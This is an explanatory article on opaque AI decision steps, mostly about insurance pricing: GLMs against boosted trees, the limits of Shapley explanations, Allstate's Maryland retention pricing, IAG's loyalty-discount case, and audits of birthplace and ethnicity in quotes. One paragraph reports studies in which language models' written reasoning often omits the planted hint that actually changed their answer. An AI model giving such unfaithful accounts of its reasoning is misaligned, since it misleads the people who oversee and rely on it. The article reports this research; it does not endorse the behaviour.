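# Untraceable decision steps in AI for insurance pricing, medical treatment and military targeting

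## What makes a decision step untraceable

An untraceable step is a point between input and decision where nobody can establish, from the available information, why an AI system produced its output. Insurers, hospitals and armed forces use such systems to help decide what a driver pays for cover, which treatment a patient gets and whom or what a weapon strikes. Much of this software is decision support, which recommends or ranks options while a person makes the formal decision. Anyone who later wants to question the outcome has to trace the decision back to the data behind it, which is often impossible.

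The path from input to decision can become untraceable at quite different points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. People tend to call all such systems "black boxes", which hides these differences.

### From inputs to a score

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes (drivers and their claims, patients and whether they survived), and a computer adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. When somebody enters the inputs for a new case, the formula returns a score, and a rule or a person turns that score into a price, a recommendation or a place on a list.

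The industry standard in insurance pricing is the generalised linear model, or GLM. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, built one from the records of 163,212 Belgian motor policyholders in 1997, and the whole model for the number of claims fits in a single table. Each characteristic has a coefficient. The coefficients add up to the logarithm of the expected number of claims, so exponentiating a coefficient turns it into a multiplier. For a driver aged 18 to 25 with a diesel car, living in the group of postcodes with the highest risk and otherwise at the reference level, the sum runs:

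```
claims per year = exp(-2.19) × exp(0.32) × exp(0.18) × exp(0.36)
                = 0.112      × 1.38      × 1.20      × 1.43
                ≈ 0.26
```

The 0.112 is the starting value for everyone, and the other three numbers are for age, fuel and postcode. A second formula of the same form predicts the cost of a claim, about 1,495 euros at the reference level. Multiplying the two results gives the technical price, roughly 167 euros a year for the reference driver before commercial adjustments. A customer could redo the calculation with a pocket calculator and dispute an individual step.

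Boosted tree models work differently, by combining many small decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 26? is the engine above 73 kilowatts?) that ends in a number. Boosting starts with the same constant for everybody, grows a small tree that predicts where the constant is wrong, adds a fraction of that correction, and repeats the process on the remaining error. Henckaerts and colleagues added a hundredth of each correction, and their claim-frequency models had between 1,400 and 2,700 trees. Each tree is easy to read, but every driver's score combines all of them, and age appears repeatedly in combination with other characteristics, so there is no "age factor" to print. Regulators can require insurers to file their pricing models on paper, and the researchers concede that printing every tree would give the regulator many pages and little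 insight.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the result on. After the first layer, no weight belongs to a single characteristic of the customer. Some of the networks in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) are hybrids that take the prediction of a GLM or a boosted model as a starting input, which can produce a readable price with an unreadable correction added to it.

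Boosted trees and neural networks are opaque because nobody can summarise their calculations in reasons that a person could check, even though anyone with access can rerun those calculations and get the same answer.

### Five causes

*How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine learning. A list of five causes is more useful for insurance pricing, medical treatment and military targeting, because some decision steps are untraceable for reasons outside the model.

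A decision step may be untraceable because the calculation is too complex to summarise, as with the 2,000 or so boosted trees, or because it is secret, even if it is fairly simple. The usual example of a secret calculation is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could read the model if its owner published it. Publishing the boosted trees would not help, because they would still be too complex to summarise.

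The provenance of data, meaning the record of its origin, date and later corrections, can be missing even when the model is fully visible. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people practise data analysis. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how the data was collected. Researchers had still used them in 125 studies of clinical prediction models, and there was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. Journals have since retracted seven articles that relied on the datasets, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that publicised the findings. A doctor could check every calculation in such a model and still not know which patients the data describes, or whether it came from real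 patients.

Sometimes the stated reason for a decision is not the real one. The main case is language models, which can write out their reasoning step by step. A common test gives the model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a planted hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours another option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely caused the change, and a faithful explanation, one that names what actually produced the output, should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts an Anthropic study of reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, in which the written reasoning acknowledged the real influence as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. These rates don't apply directly to other systems; *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, describes faithfulness as varying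 with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may well be right, but someone reading the reasoning would still not learn what changed the answer.

The remaining cause is that nobody kept a record. Suppose an insurer retrains its model every month and overwrites the old version. If a customer complains in June about a price from March, the insurer can no longer examine the model that set it, however readable that model was.

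### Shapley values, and a premium of 700

The usual response to complexity is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method (or the model itself) produces after the fact. Shapley values are among the best known. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to model outputs under the name SHAP. The credit that goes to input i is:

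```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
       S
```

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S take this person's values and the rest stay at a baseline. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is how much i changes the output when it joins S. The result is the average change from adding i when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

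In an invented example, a car premium is 400 at baseline, 450 for a city address alone, 500 for a young driver alone and 700 for a young driver in the city. The two inputs can be added in only two orders.

| | Added first | Added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City address | 450 − 400 = 50 | 700 − 500 = 200 | 125 |
| Young driver | 500 − 400 = 100 | 700 − 450 = 250 | 175 |

The credits sum to 300, the difference between 400 and 700. The young driver reads "city address: 125" and considers moving out of the city. Moving would lower the premium from 700 to 500, saving 200 rather than 125.

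The arithmetic is correct. The two separate surcharges come to 150, and a further 150 applies only to people who are both young and urban. The Shapley method assigns half of that joint surcharge, 75, to each characteristic, but a driver who no longer has one of them avoids the full 150. So 125 is a correct share of the 300 but is not the amount the driver would save, which is presumably what the driver wanted to know.

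In this example the credit at least points in the right direction, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this isn't guaranteed. For reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a change in an input. A positive credit doesn't guarantee that raising the input raises the output, nor does a credit of zero guarantee that the input has no effect. The main theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to linear models, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. It proposes changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result instead.

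*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which exact Shapley values credit an irrelevant input and give nothing to a relevant one. Exact values also take a lot of computation. The Belgian portfolio has eleven risk factors and hence 2,048 groups to evaluate, and the number doubles with every factor added, so practical software approximates. The original general-purpose version does this by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes, but a driver's age and years of driving experience are plainly not independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that repairing the mathematical problems introduces new complexity, such as the need to reason about what causes what.

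### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining opaque models is a mistake when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. An explanation may also reach the same outputs using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS never used it.

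Rudin also argues that readable models lose little or no accuracy compared with opaque ones, at least where the inputs are meaningful columns in a table. She cites a list of three if-then rules, using age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS did with more than 130 inputs. Her theoretical reason is that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that collection, the more likely it is to contain one that people can read. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

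For tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. *Risk prediction of 30-day mortality after stroke using machine learning* concludes that machine learning is likely to improve only modestly on carefully built statistical models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models, which sum one readable curve per input, as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, though weaker where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), ran sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they match less readable models. The evidence from insurance is less favourable to Rudin. In the Belgian data, boosted trees predicted claim frequency better than the GLM in all six test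 splits, though no method was clearly best at predicting the cost of claims. An insurer competing for low-risk customers has a reason to want the more accurate frequency predictions.

A model can also be hard to understand even if it belongs to a family considered readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that additive models with paired inputs often learn curves so jagged that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against knowledge of the field.

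The most serious objection to Rudin concerns tasks such as image recognition. A model receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and because no single pixel means anything, there is no table of factors to publish. Opponents can fairly say that no readable model matches a deep network here. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large gains in computer vision and answers with prototype networks, which classify a bird by matching parts of the picture, such as the head, to parts of training photographs. She reports that these have so far been about as accurate as the networks they derive from. They are a real but partial improvement. The reader can see which parts matched, but the measure of similarity is learned by a network, and why it scores two heads as alike remains obscure. Opaque models are therefore likely to stay in use for medical scans and drone footage.

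### Four checks, and the habit of skipping them

A person who faces an output can test it in four ways. The times below are rough.

| Check | What the person does | Time | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Confirms that the facts in the system are correct and current | Minutes, given access | The list of inputs and the true facts | Little |
| Independent check | Compares the output with evidence the system did not use or supply | Minutes to days | A separate source | Knowledge of the field |
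| Reasoning check | Judges whether the steps to the output are sound | Hours to weeks | A readable model or a faithful explanation | Knowledge of the field and of modelling |
| Track-record check | Judges the output by the system's measured error rate on similar cases | Minutes to look up, months or years to compile | Many past outputs with known outcomes | Statistics |

The input check takes little effort and catches more errors than one might expect. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of all surveys contain an error; with 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. The independent check can reveal a problem even to people who don't understand the model. In Rudin's example, a proprietary model that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires rated the air as good while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash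 on their cars.

A reasoning check can find faults that the other checks miss. Researchers working on X-ray diagnosis discovered that their network was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of equipment rather than disease. The network could have had an excellent track record on the same machines and then been less accurate at a hospital with different ones. The weak point of every track record is that it applies only to similar cases, so an error rate measured on data of unknown origin can't be used to judge the network's accuracy for any real patient.

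All four depend on someone checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. A doctor shows it by sending home a visibly ill patient because the risk score is low, but not by following a score that nothing contradicts. Experimenters have looked for the bias in clinicians and in people making military judgements. It probably does the most damage to the independent check, because a second opinion is much less useful when the person giving it has already seen the first.

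## Renewal pricing at Allstate and IAG

The price on a renewal notice can be quite different from the technical price that a model like the Belgian one produces, because some insurers also predict how each customer will react to a price increase. In 2013, Earnix, which sells software for this, surveyed 73 executives and pricing specialists at large North American insurers. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate’s Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020), 45% were using "price optimization", which considers factors other than risk, and another 29% planned to start.

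A typical calculation begins with a risk model that estimates the cost of claims. A second model, called a retention or demand model, predicts how likely the customer is to renew if the price rises by 2%, 5% or 10%. The insurer then chooses a price change that suits its profit and retention targets, within caps on price changes. Finally, it deducts discounts and adds government charges. The customer sees last year's price, this year's price and perhaps a list of discounts. Two people with the same estimated risk can therefore pay different amounts without being able to tell.

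### Allstate's Maryland filing

In 2013 Allstate, a US car insurer, asked the Maryland Insurance Administration for permission to move about 93,000 customers from an old risk model to a new one. For some customers, the two models' prices differed by thousands of dollars. Allstate said it wanted to avoid "extreme premium changes" that might drive customers to competitors, so it gave each policyholder an individual factor that moved the price only part of the way. The table of factors was 1,101 pages long. The factors depended partly on retention models with dozens of inputs, including the current premium, the number of past renewals, the number of vehicles and the number of women on the policy.

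Outsiders know how this would have worked because Maryland's regulators asked Allstate for more information than it first provided. In 2014 the company added three prices for each of 92,792 policies: what the customer was paying, what the new risk model indicated and what Allstate proposed to charge. That May a Maryland regulator, Geoffrey Cabin, disapproved the plan, writing that Allstate was failing to treat "all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally", as The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020) reports. Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and the public database lists it as withdrawn. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that Allstate withdrew it only after receiving the denial letter. The plan never took effect in Maryland.

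The Markup, a news organisation, analysed the table six years later together with the consumer group Consumer Reports (2020). The analysts matched the policies to census data by zip code, dropped 70 that had no match, and fitted a linear formula to the proposed prices:

```
proposed price ≈ -34.51 + 0.94 × current price + 0.12 × price under new risk model
```

On average, an extra dollar in the current price raised the proposed price by 94 cents, while an extra dollar in the new risk estimate raised it by 12 cents. These averages are weak evidence by themselves, because any slow transition keeps prices close to their old levels. The differences between groups of customers are more informative.

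| Group | Share of policies | Change due under the new risk model | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 52.52% | Median decrease of $150.04 | Median decrease of $1.92, never more than 0.5% |
| Small increase | 45.50% | Median increase of 21.8% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 1.97% | $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

Everyone in the last group was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than double the median.

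One customer in the first group shows what the caps did:

```
current premium, six months              $6,149.75
premium under the new risk model         $1,795.52
decrease due                             $4,354.23   (71%)
largest decrease under the 0.5% cap         $30.75
decrease Allstate proposed                   $5.83
new premium                              $6,143.92
```

He would have kept paying 3.4 times what Allstate thought his risk justified. The cap doesn't fully explain his price either, because it would have allowed a decrease five times as large. The rest presumably comes from his individual factor, but the published analysis doesn't explain how Allstate arrived at it.

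The Markup's main complaint was about the big spenders, whom it described as being on a "suckers list". It compared two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County. One was paying $2,617.42, was due an increase of 21.7% and would have received 20.0%. The other was paying $814.48, was due 21.8% and would have received 4.8%. Allstate planned to treat the first man worse, but both would have paid less than the new risk model indicated, so by Allstate's own estimate neither was paying too much. The customers paying too much were the ones due a decrease, who made up more than half of the portfolio. Their overpayment seems to me the stronger ground for complaint.

 

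A decision tree with three levels of questions reproduced the grouping for 99.69% of the policies the analysts had set aside for testing. That figure slightly overstates the tree's performance, because its inputs included the gap between the current price and the new risk price, which almost entirely determines whether a customer gets an increase or a decrease. But the tree also correctly identified 356 of the 366 large increases. Most of the 1,101 pages could thus be reduced to two thresholds, a current price above $1,883.97 and a due increase of at least $381.

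Another 200 policyholders met both conditions but would still have received an increase of only about 5%. One of them appears to be a 42-year-old woman in Baltimore County who was paying $1,885.32, just over the threshold. She was due an increase of $1,167 but would have paid only $86 more. Another woman of the same age in the same county was due almost the same increase but was already paying $3,610.58, and Allstate proposed to charge her $706 more. The analysis can't explain the exceptions. Because it infers Allstate's rules from the prices, it also can't separate the effect of the retention models from that of any other rule the company applied.

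Men, people aged 41 to 62 and residents of zip codes that were at least 75% "nonwhite" were overrepresented among customers facing large increases. Of the customers aged 63 or older, 70.8% were due a decrease. The median decrease they were due was $163.79, but the median decrease Allstate proposed was $1.64.

Allstate received the analysis and its code before publication and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It replied that its rating plans comply with the law and that the reporting was "inaccurate and misleading" because it concerned a plan "that was never used". Nobody in Maryland paid these prices. Allstate's filings in at least ten other states mentioned a retention model, but The Markup could not establish whether those models worked the same way. Anyone can rerun the Maryland analysis, because The Markup's *investigation-allstates-algorithm* contains the code and the cleaned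 data.

Related allegations against Allstate followed in Texas and California. The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate Over Secret Suckers List* (2020) covers the Texas lawsuit, and its *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) covers the California proceeding, in which the parties had just agreed to mediation.

### IAG's loyalty discounts

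Insurance Australia Group (IAG) is the largest general insurer in Australia. In August 2023 the securities regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued two IAG subsidiaries over home insurance. The subsidiaries had promised discounts to customers who stayed for years or held several policies. ASIC (2023) alleges that their pricing algorithm gave, or may have given, some of those customers larger price increases before applying the discount.

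In a hypothetical example, two neighbours each had an initial premium of $1,000 last year. The demand model predicts that the newer customer might leave, so her premium rises by 4% to $1,040. The longer-standing customer looks likely to stay, so his rises by 12% to $1,120. He then gets a loyalty discount of 12.5%, or $140, and pays $980. His renewal notice correctly lists a $140 discount, yet he pays only $60 less than his neighbour. If his premium had also risen by 4%, he would have paid $910 after the 12.5% discount.

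ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) alleges that the subsidiaries used three successive demand models between August 2017 and January 2023 to give smaller premium increases to customers who were likely to leave and larger ones to customers who were likely to stay. Some inputs, such as the number of years a customer had held a policy, allegedly also determined the discount. ASIC further alleges that the insurers did not know whether, or how much, these inputs affected any individual customer's premium, which would make the step untraceable even to the companies that ran it.

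IAG rejected the allegations in 2023 and said it would defend the case, as Life Insurance International's *Australian regulator sues IAG’s units for misleading insurance customers* reports. The subsidiaries gave more detail in a parallel class action brought by the law firm Slater and Gordon (2024), which calls the alleged increases a "loyalty tax". In Insurance Australia Limited's *Defence* (2025), they admit using demand models with roughly 50 to 80 factors, which until September 2021 included how long a customer had held a policy. They deny misleading anyone, arguing that demand was only one input and that business rules, some based on a customer's years with the insurer, limited price changes. They say the initial premium came from all the models and rules combined, "the attributes of the other policies within the optimisation process" and business judgment.

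The point about the rules is a real answer to ASIC, because a tight enough limit could have protected loyal customers from the larger increases. The rest of the account describes a price that is harder to trace. If a premium depended on the other policies in the same optimisation, nobody could recompute it from the customer's own details alone, and business judgment may leave no calculation to repeat. The insurers could still have estimated the effect of loyalty by changing a customer's years of membership and rerunning the optimisation, if they had kept the models and data.

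IAG has investigated its pricing internally at least once. Romero (2026), in *IAG defeats ASIC's bid to strip privilege from key pricing report*, describes a taskforce of up to 300 people and expected refunds of about $380 million across some four million policies. The refunds relate to a wider set of pricing problems and are not an admission in ASIC's case. In 2020, an actuary on the project wrote a technical paper about whether the algorithms applied advertised discounts properly. ASIC had seen the paper under a confidentiality agreement and wanted to use it at trial. Justice Rofe (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, ruled in February that legal professional privilege protects the paper, so ASIC could not use it.

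The liability hearing ended on 1 May 2026, and Justice Anderson reserved judgment. ASIC had not listed a decision by the end of August, so the claims about the demand model remain allegations.

A separate case did end in findings against one of the subsidiaries. In June 2023, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, Justice Abraham (2023) made declarations by consent about a "Cupping Mechanism" that operated from 2014 to 2019. It applied when discounts would have cut a renewal premium by more than a set percentage. The court found that the insurer had falsely told customers that their premiums included the full value of their discounts, according to ASIC's *23-179MR IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023). The mechanism capped premium decreases, which required no prediction of anyone's behaviour.

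### Accuracy, smoothing and loyal customers

Actuaries have a good argument for accurate risk models, including the boosted trees that beat the linear model on claim frequency in Belgium. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $400 a year and half cost it $600, and it charges everyone $500. A competitor that can tell them apart offers the first half $420. They switch, and the first insurer now collects $500 each from people who cost it $600. A more accurate model also stops careful drivers from subsidising the others. But if prices track individual risk closely enough, they undermine the pooling of risk that insurance exists to provide. *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports that Jon Godfread, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, acknowledged this conflict at an actuarial seminar in 2026 and had no solution to offer.

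There is also a reasonable case for smoothing. A better model can imply an increase of 60% for someone whose driving hasn't changed, and most households would rather have it phased in over several years. Insurers limited such jumps long before they had retention models. Allstate's lawyer argued that the company's method replaced an "ad hoc, judgmental practice" with "uniform, mathematical rigor".

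Smoothing justifies the Maryland increases much better than the decreases, because nobody needs protection from a sudden drop in their bill. At 5.02% per renewal, a customer due a 21.8% increase would reach the new price in about two years. At 0.5% per renewal, the man paying $6,149.75 would need 246 renewals, or 123 years, to reach his new price, though Allstate might well have changed the caps in later filings.

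Allstate also told Georgia's regulators that the changes in a later plan were revenue neutral and so did not harm customers. That defence would not have worked in Maryland, because the proposed decreases there totalled about $120,000 (an average of $2.46 across 48,700 policies), while the 1,831 large increases alone would have brought in at least $320,000.

Consumer advocates object less to smoothing prices than to using predicted loyalty to decide which customers get it. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, said of Allstate's customers, "If they were not likely to leave the company, they wanted to charge more." An insurer could smooth prices without a retention model by applying the same caps to everybody. By 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements prohibiting price optimisation, although The Markup reports that Allstate denied its method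 was price optimisation.

Customers can negotiate a lower premium without understanding the pricing model. Mondaq's *ASIC Puts Motor Vehicle Premium Transparency Under The Spotlight* summarises a review of car insurance documents from five Australian insurers. Customers often could not work out from their renewal papers why their premium had changed. But more than 30% of those who contacted their insurer negotiated a lower price without giving up any cover, which means the insurer had first quoted them more than it was willing to accept.

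### What a US regulator can verify

Most US states forbid "unfairly discriminatory" prices, meaning different prices for customers with similar risk. Insurers file their rating plans with state regulators. The regulators' professional body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), advises them on which documents to request for linear models, random forests and boosted trees.

A reviewer can recompute a customer's price from a linear model's coefficients. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. For forests and boosted trees, a reviewer can check the source of the data, the number and depth of the trees, and the errors on policies held out of training. Charts can show how the output changes with each input, but they have the same weaknesses as Shapley values and similar explanations.

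The Maryland caps came after the risk model, so documents about the model alone would not have revealed them. The table of three prices per policy revealed the caps, and comparing those prices requires no knowledge of how the model works. A regulator looking for retention pricing would do well to ask for that table first, but The Markup and Consumer Reports found it in only one of hundreds of Allstate filings.

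Regulators often don't know what to ask for. "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names," Piazza said. New Mexico's regulators had approved an Allstate filing without review and could not say whether the filing included a retention model. Allstate listed Nevada and West Virginia among the states where it used one, but Nevada officials believed the company had never used one there, and West Virginia officials found no record of one. Insurers can also mark attachments to filings as trade secrets, which keeps the public from seeing them even when the regulator has copies.

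*Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) cites NAIC surveys in which 40% of car insurers in 2021 and 46% of home insurers in 2023 were using machine learning to set rates, planning to use it or exploring the idea.

The NAIC's newest regulatory tool is its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires and checklists that states can choose to use. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* dates the draft to July 2025 and the expected pilots to early 2026. Godfread said the pilot was still in its learning phase. The tool covers which AI systems an insurer has, who oversees them and how the company manages the risks. A regulator could learn from the answers that a retention model exists, which would have helped in New Mexico, but a completed checklist won't show why one driver's premium rose by 20%.

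Models from outside vendors are even harder to check. The law firm Fenwick says insurance departments do not regulate these vendors directly. It expected the NAIC to propose a model law on them in 2026, possibly with licensing. Until states adopt such a law, regulators have to question the insurer. Godfread holds the insurer and its board responsible for the decision, but an insurer that buys a score may never have seen the formula behind it.

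## What quote tests and the right to an explanation reveal about a price

Customers can test an insurer's pricing model without being able to inspect it, by requesting quotes. A paired-quote test compares the quotes for two profiles that differ in one fact. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, ran this kind of test on a popular Italian comparison website. In the second half of January 2024, they requested quotes for 7,680 invented driver profiles and received offers from six insurers. The cheapest quote for a driver born in Morocco was typically €125 higher than the cheapest quote for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

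The researchers also submitted some queries twice, unchanged. In 98% of these control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other, while practically none of the Morocco–Milan pairs were that close. Random fluctuation can't explain this gap, so birthplace affected the price. Quote tests let outsiders do what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend to people who can run the model themselves.

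A quote test can't show how birthplace got into the price, because several causes could produce the same €125. The risk model may contain a surcharge, or a later rule may add one. A demand model may predict that people born abroad are less likely to shop around. Or a cheap insurer may have offered no quote, leaving a more expensive competitor at the top of the list.

A single pair can also mislead, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. In the invented example with the premium of 700, a city address adds 200 to a young driver's premium but only 50 to an older driver's. Auditors therefore test thousands of profiles, but they still see only prices for new customers. An invented driver has no history with the insurer, so the tests would not reveal the loyalty pricing that ASIC alleges against IAG.

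### Birthplace and gender in Italy

Rondina and colleagues were repeating an audit by Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*. In July 2020, the earlier team tested 2,160 profiles on a comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They varied gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, annual mileage and claims record. For each combination of the other facts, they requested quotes for all 12 combinations of gender and birthplace one after another in random order, so that a general price change during the test would not distort the comparison.

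After a 2011 court ruling, EU insurers may not use gender to set premiums. In 2014 Italy's insurance supervisor also asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account. The audit tested whether prices met this condition, known as "fairness through unawareness":

```
price(birthplace A, all other facts) = price(birthplace B, all other facts)
```

They did not. The table shows the median price difference in each audit, for the cheapest quote and for the average of the five cheapest.

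| Comparison | 2020, cheapest | 2020, five cheapest | 2024, cheapest | 2024, five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €17 | €39 | – | – |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €57 | €84 | – | – |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €56 | €78 | – | – |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | – | – | €125 | €252 |
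| Born in China, not Milan | – | – | €103 | €128 |
| Woman, not man | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The text of the 2025 paper gives the average surcharge for Morocco as €200, but its tables show €148 for the cheapest quote and €371 for the five cheapest. In the tables, €200 is the figure for China. The larger Naples gap in 2024 doesn't show that discrimination increased, because only Rome and Naples appear in both audits and the other characteristics of the profiles also changed.

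The invented drivers had bad claims records far more often than real drivers do, so these medians also don't show what real immigrants pay on average. Fabris and colleagues checked a more typical group, 32-year-olds with good records, directly on one insurer's website. The median surcharge there for a birthplace in Ghana or Laos was €213, and it was more than €1,000 for the worst-affected 5% of pairs. Gaps were smaller on the comparison website because drivers could turn to other companies, and four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace at all.

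The zero for gender means that neither men nor women paid more overall, but individual pairs still differed. In 2020, the average of the five cheapest quotes differed by no more than €5 in only 39% of the male–female pairs, against 89% of the control pairs. Missing quotes account for some of the largest differences. In the 5% of pairs with the biggest gaps at women's expense, the insurer with the man's cheapest quote was absent from the woman's results 84% of the time. The audit data don't show whether the insurer declined to quote or the request timed out. Some comparison sites had told the Italian supervisor that timeouts explained missing quotes.

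A quote test can sometimes rule out a reason, though. One company told Italian anti-discrimination officials that it used birthplace to indicate where a driver had learned to drive. Fabris and colleagues tested the insurer's website by stating that the driver had arrived in Italy two years before getting a licence, and the surcharge remained. Claims statistics are also unlikely to explain the surcharge, at least for Laos, because only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. The published figures for Ghana and Laos on that website are identical, which suggests that the company put both countries in one category and charged everyone in it more.

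### Area and ethnicity in Britain

Insurers can lawfully use a driver's address, and in Italy it affected quotes more than birthplace did. In the 2024 audit, moving a driver from Milan to Naples raised the cheapest quote by a median of €147. But an address is also a clue to who lives nearby, and British insurers and consumer advocates disagree about whether people in minority neighbourhoods pay too much.

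In March 2022, Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, reported an "ethnicity penalty" in car insurance. The penalty was at least £280 a year in postcodes where more than half the population came from ethnic minorities, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. The charity's staff had made 649 "mystery shops" in England with six personas and eight postcodes, keeping the car, job and no-claims history largely the same. Hann, Lynn and colleagues report in *Discriminatory Pricing* that the charity also had budget data from more than 18,000 people who had come to it with debts, and that the people of colour among them spent £250 more a year on car insurance than the white people.

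The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, but conceded that the report "raises an important public policy debate". Direct Line, a large insurer, attributed any price difference to "a range of risk characteristics". Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* lists some characteristics that vary by area, such as past claims, traffic density and local repair prices.

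The quote tests support the insurers' claim that they don't price ethnicity directly. Byrne, in *Pricing risk* (2024), collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten Irish insurers and found no significant difference in quotes for people with different names at the same location. But average quotes were higher in areas with large non-white populations. Byrne notes that Citizens Advice had found the same pattern, and that neither study could explain it.

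Location can also change how much other facts about a driver affect the quote. Irish Tech News reports that working in retail raised a driver's quote by 35% in Balbriggan, from €555 to €747, but by only 5% in Glenageary, from €512 to €540. Both places are in County Dublin.

To find out whether higher risk explains the higher prices, researchers need the insurers' own data. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, collected it. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, analysed 6.1 million policies covering 2019 to early 2024. Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*, reported their findings that December. In simplified form, their formula was:

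```
log(premium) ≈ a × log(expected claims cost)
             + b × (share of minority residents in the area)
             + adjustments for age, policy, insurer and location
```

The number b, which measures how much premiums rise with the minority share when the other terms are equal, was positive but small. In Luton, where 43% of people in the sample areas belonged to ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. The formula gave £599 for a comparable area where everyone was white, leaving £28 unexplained, compared with £13 in Bradford and £4 in Ipswich. Without the adjustments, the gap for Luton was almost £300.

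The FCA's researchers and Citizens Advice found raw gaps of similar size and disagree mainly about the cause. The researchers attribute most of the gap to risk, but they measure risk by "expected claims cost", which is the insurers' own estimate. If an insurer's risk model overestimates the claims of drivers in Luton, this method counts the overcharge as explained by risk.

The FCA's team knew about this problem and tried to use actual claims instead, but 53% of the values were missing or zero. In a simpler comparison, expected costs exceeded actual costs by about the same amount almost everywhere, and by somewhat more in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents. The pattern reversed when the researchers left out the zeros. There is no clear sign that the risk models lead to overcharging in minority areas, but the check is weakest in the areas with the most minority residents.

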